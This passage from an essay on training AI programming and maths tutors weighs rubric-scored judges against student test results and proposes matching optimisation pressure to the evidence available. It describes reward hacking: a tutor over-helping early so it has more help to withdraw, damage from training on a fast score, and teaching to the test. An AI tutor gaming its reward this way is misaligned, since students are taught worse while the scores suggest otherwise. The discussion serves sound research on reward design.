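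The judge would need to see why the tutor reduced its help. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) studies a programming tutor that raises and lowers its level of help. For each moment when the tutor returned to its lightest help, the researchers reconstructed the support it had just given, everything the learner wrote, and whether the tutor later gave away a decision it had left open. In 28 cases the learner had written nothing, so there was little sign that they were ready for less help. A rubric item that rewarded any reduction in help would credit those cases too. It could also teach a tutor to help too much at first so that it had more help to withdraw.

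No study has shown that training on items like these improves teaching. Rescoring the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index for a learner who progresses removed most of the reward for repetition, but the score still didn't match educators' ratings.

### The case for keeping rubrics

One reason not to abandon rubrics for test results, despite the many ways rubrics can fail, is speed. A judge can grade thousands of replies while one class sits a test, and in Taiwan each student produced a single exam result after five months. But a fast score is an advantage only if it rewards the right behavior. In the medical experiment, training on such a score did serious damage within 50 steps.

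Teachers can also read a rubric and object to what it rewards. A teacher who sees the item "does not reveal the answer" can point out that a stuck student may need a worked example. A gain in test scores doesn't show what the tutor did. But people can approve every item in a rubric without noticing what kind of reply the total score favors, as happened with the reply that scored 8 points out of 13. Teachers should therefore read the highest-scoring replies as well as the items.

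The best argument for rubrics is that they let a developer forbid clear faults. We don't need a trial to know that a tutor shouldn't teach false mathematics, and rewarding student results may not prevent it. This argument justifies a few requirements, but not a score to maximise. It also applies to fewer faults than rubric writers tend to assume. For example, revealing the answer before a student has tried is usually a mistake, but in the experiment with GPT-5 feedback, students who got the answer and an explanation straight after their attempt scored higher on the test.

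Test results measure learning more directly than rubric scores do, but they have weaknesses that no rubric would fix. They are slow and noisy, and a developer can compensate only by using them to train fewer decisions, such as which of four openings the tutor uses, instead of every word. Training on them also encourages teaching to the test. A tutor rewarded for results on bracket equations might drill those and neglect word problems, and new bracket equations wouldn't reveal this. The developer therefore also needs a transfer test, such as one with word problems, whose results are never used in the reward.

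### Matching the training to the evidence

The developer should first correct the judge's errors and fill the gaps in the rubric. If high-scoring tutors still teach no better in a trial, the developer should stop maximising the score and keep only the requirements.

How hard a developer trains should then depend on what they know. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no study has tested it as a procedure.

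| Evidence the developer has | Optimisation it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the rubric | None. Use the score to find replies for people to read |
| The highest-scoring output suits different students, and teachers confirm the judge's credits | Criteria in the prompt, or a choice among a few replies, with requirements for clear faults |
| Teachers who haven't seen the rubric also prefer the high-scoring replies | Light fine-tuning, stopped when their preference stops growing |
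| Students of the trained tutor do better on unaided tests in a randomised trial | The same kind of training, up to the scores the trial covered |
| Hundreds of unaided results for each option in a recurring choice | Training that choice on the results, with the requirements still in place |

The last row doesn't depend on the others, so a developer with many students and a poor rubric could start there, training only the choice of problems or openings and not the model's replies. In the other rows, the developer needs new evidence from the tutor produced by the previous step before each increase in pressure. For the third row, a developer might show teachers 100 pairs of replies without revealing which scored higher. If the teachers preferred the higher-scoring reply in at least 61 pairs, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance. After a round of fine-tuning, the developer would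 repeat the comparison with the new tutor's replies, and a result near 50 would be a reason to go back to the previous version.
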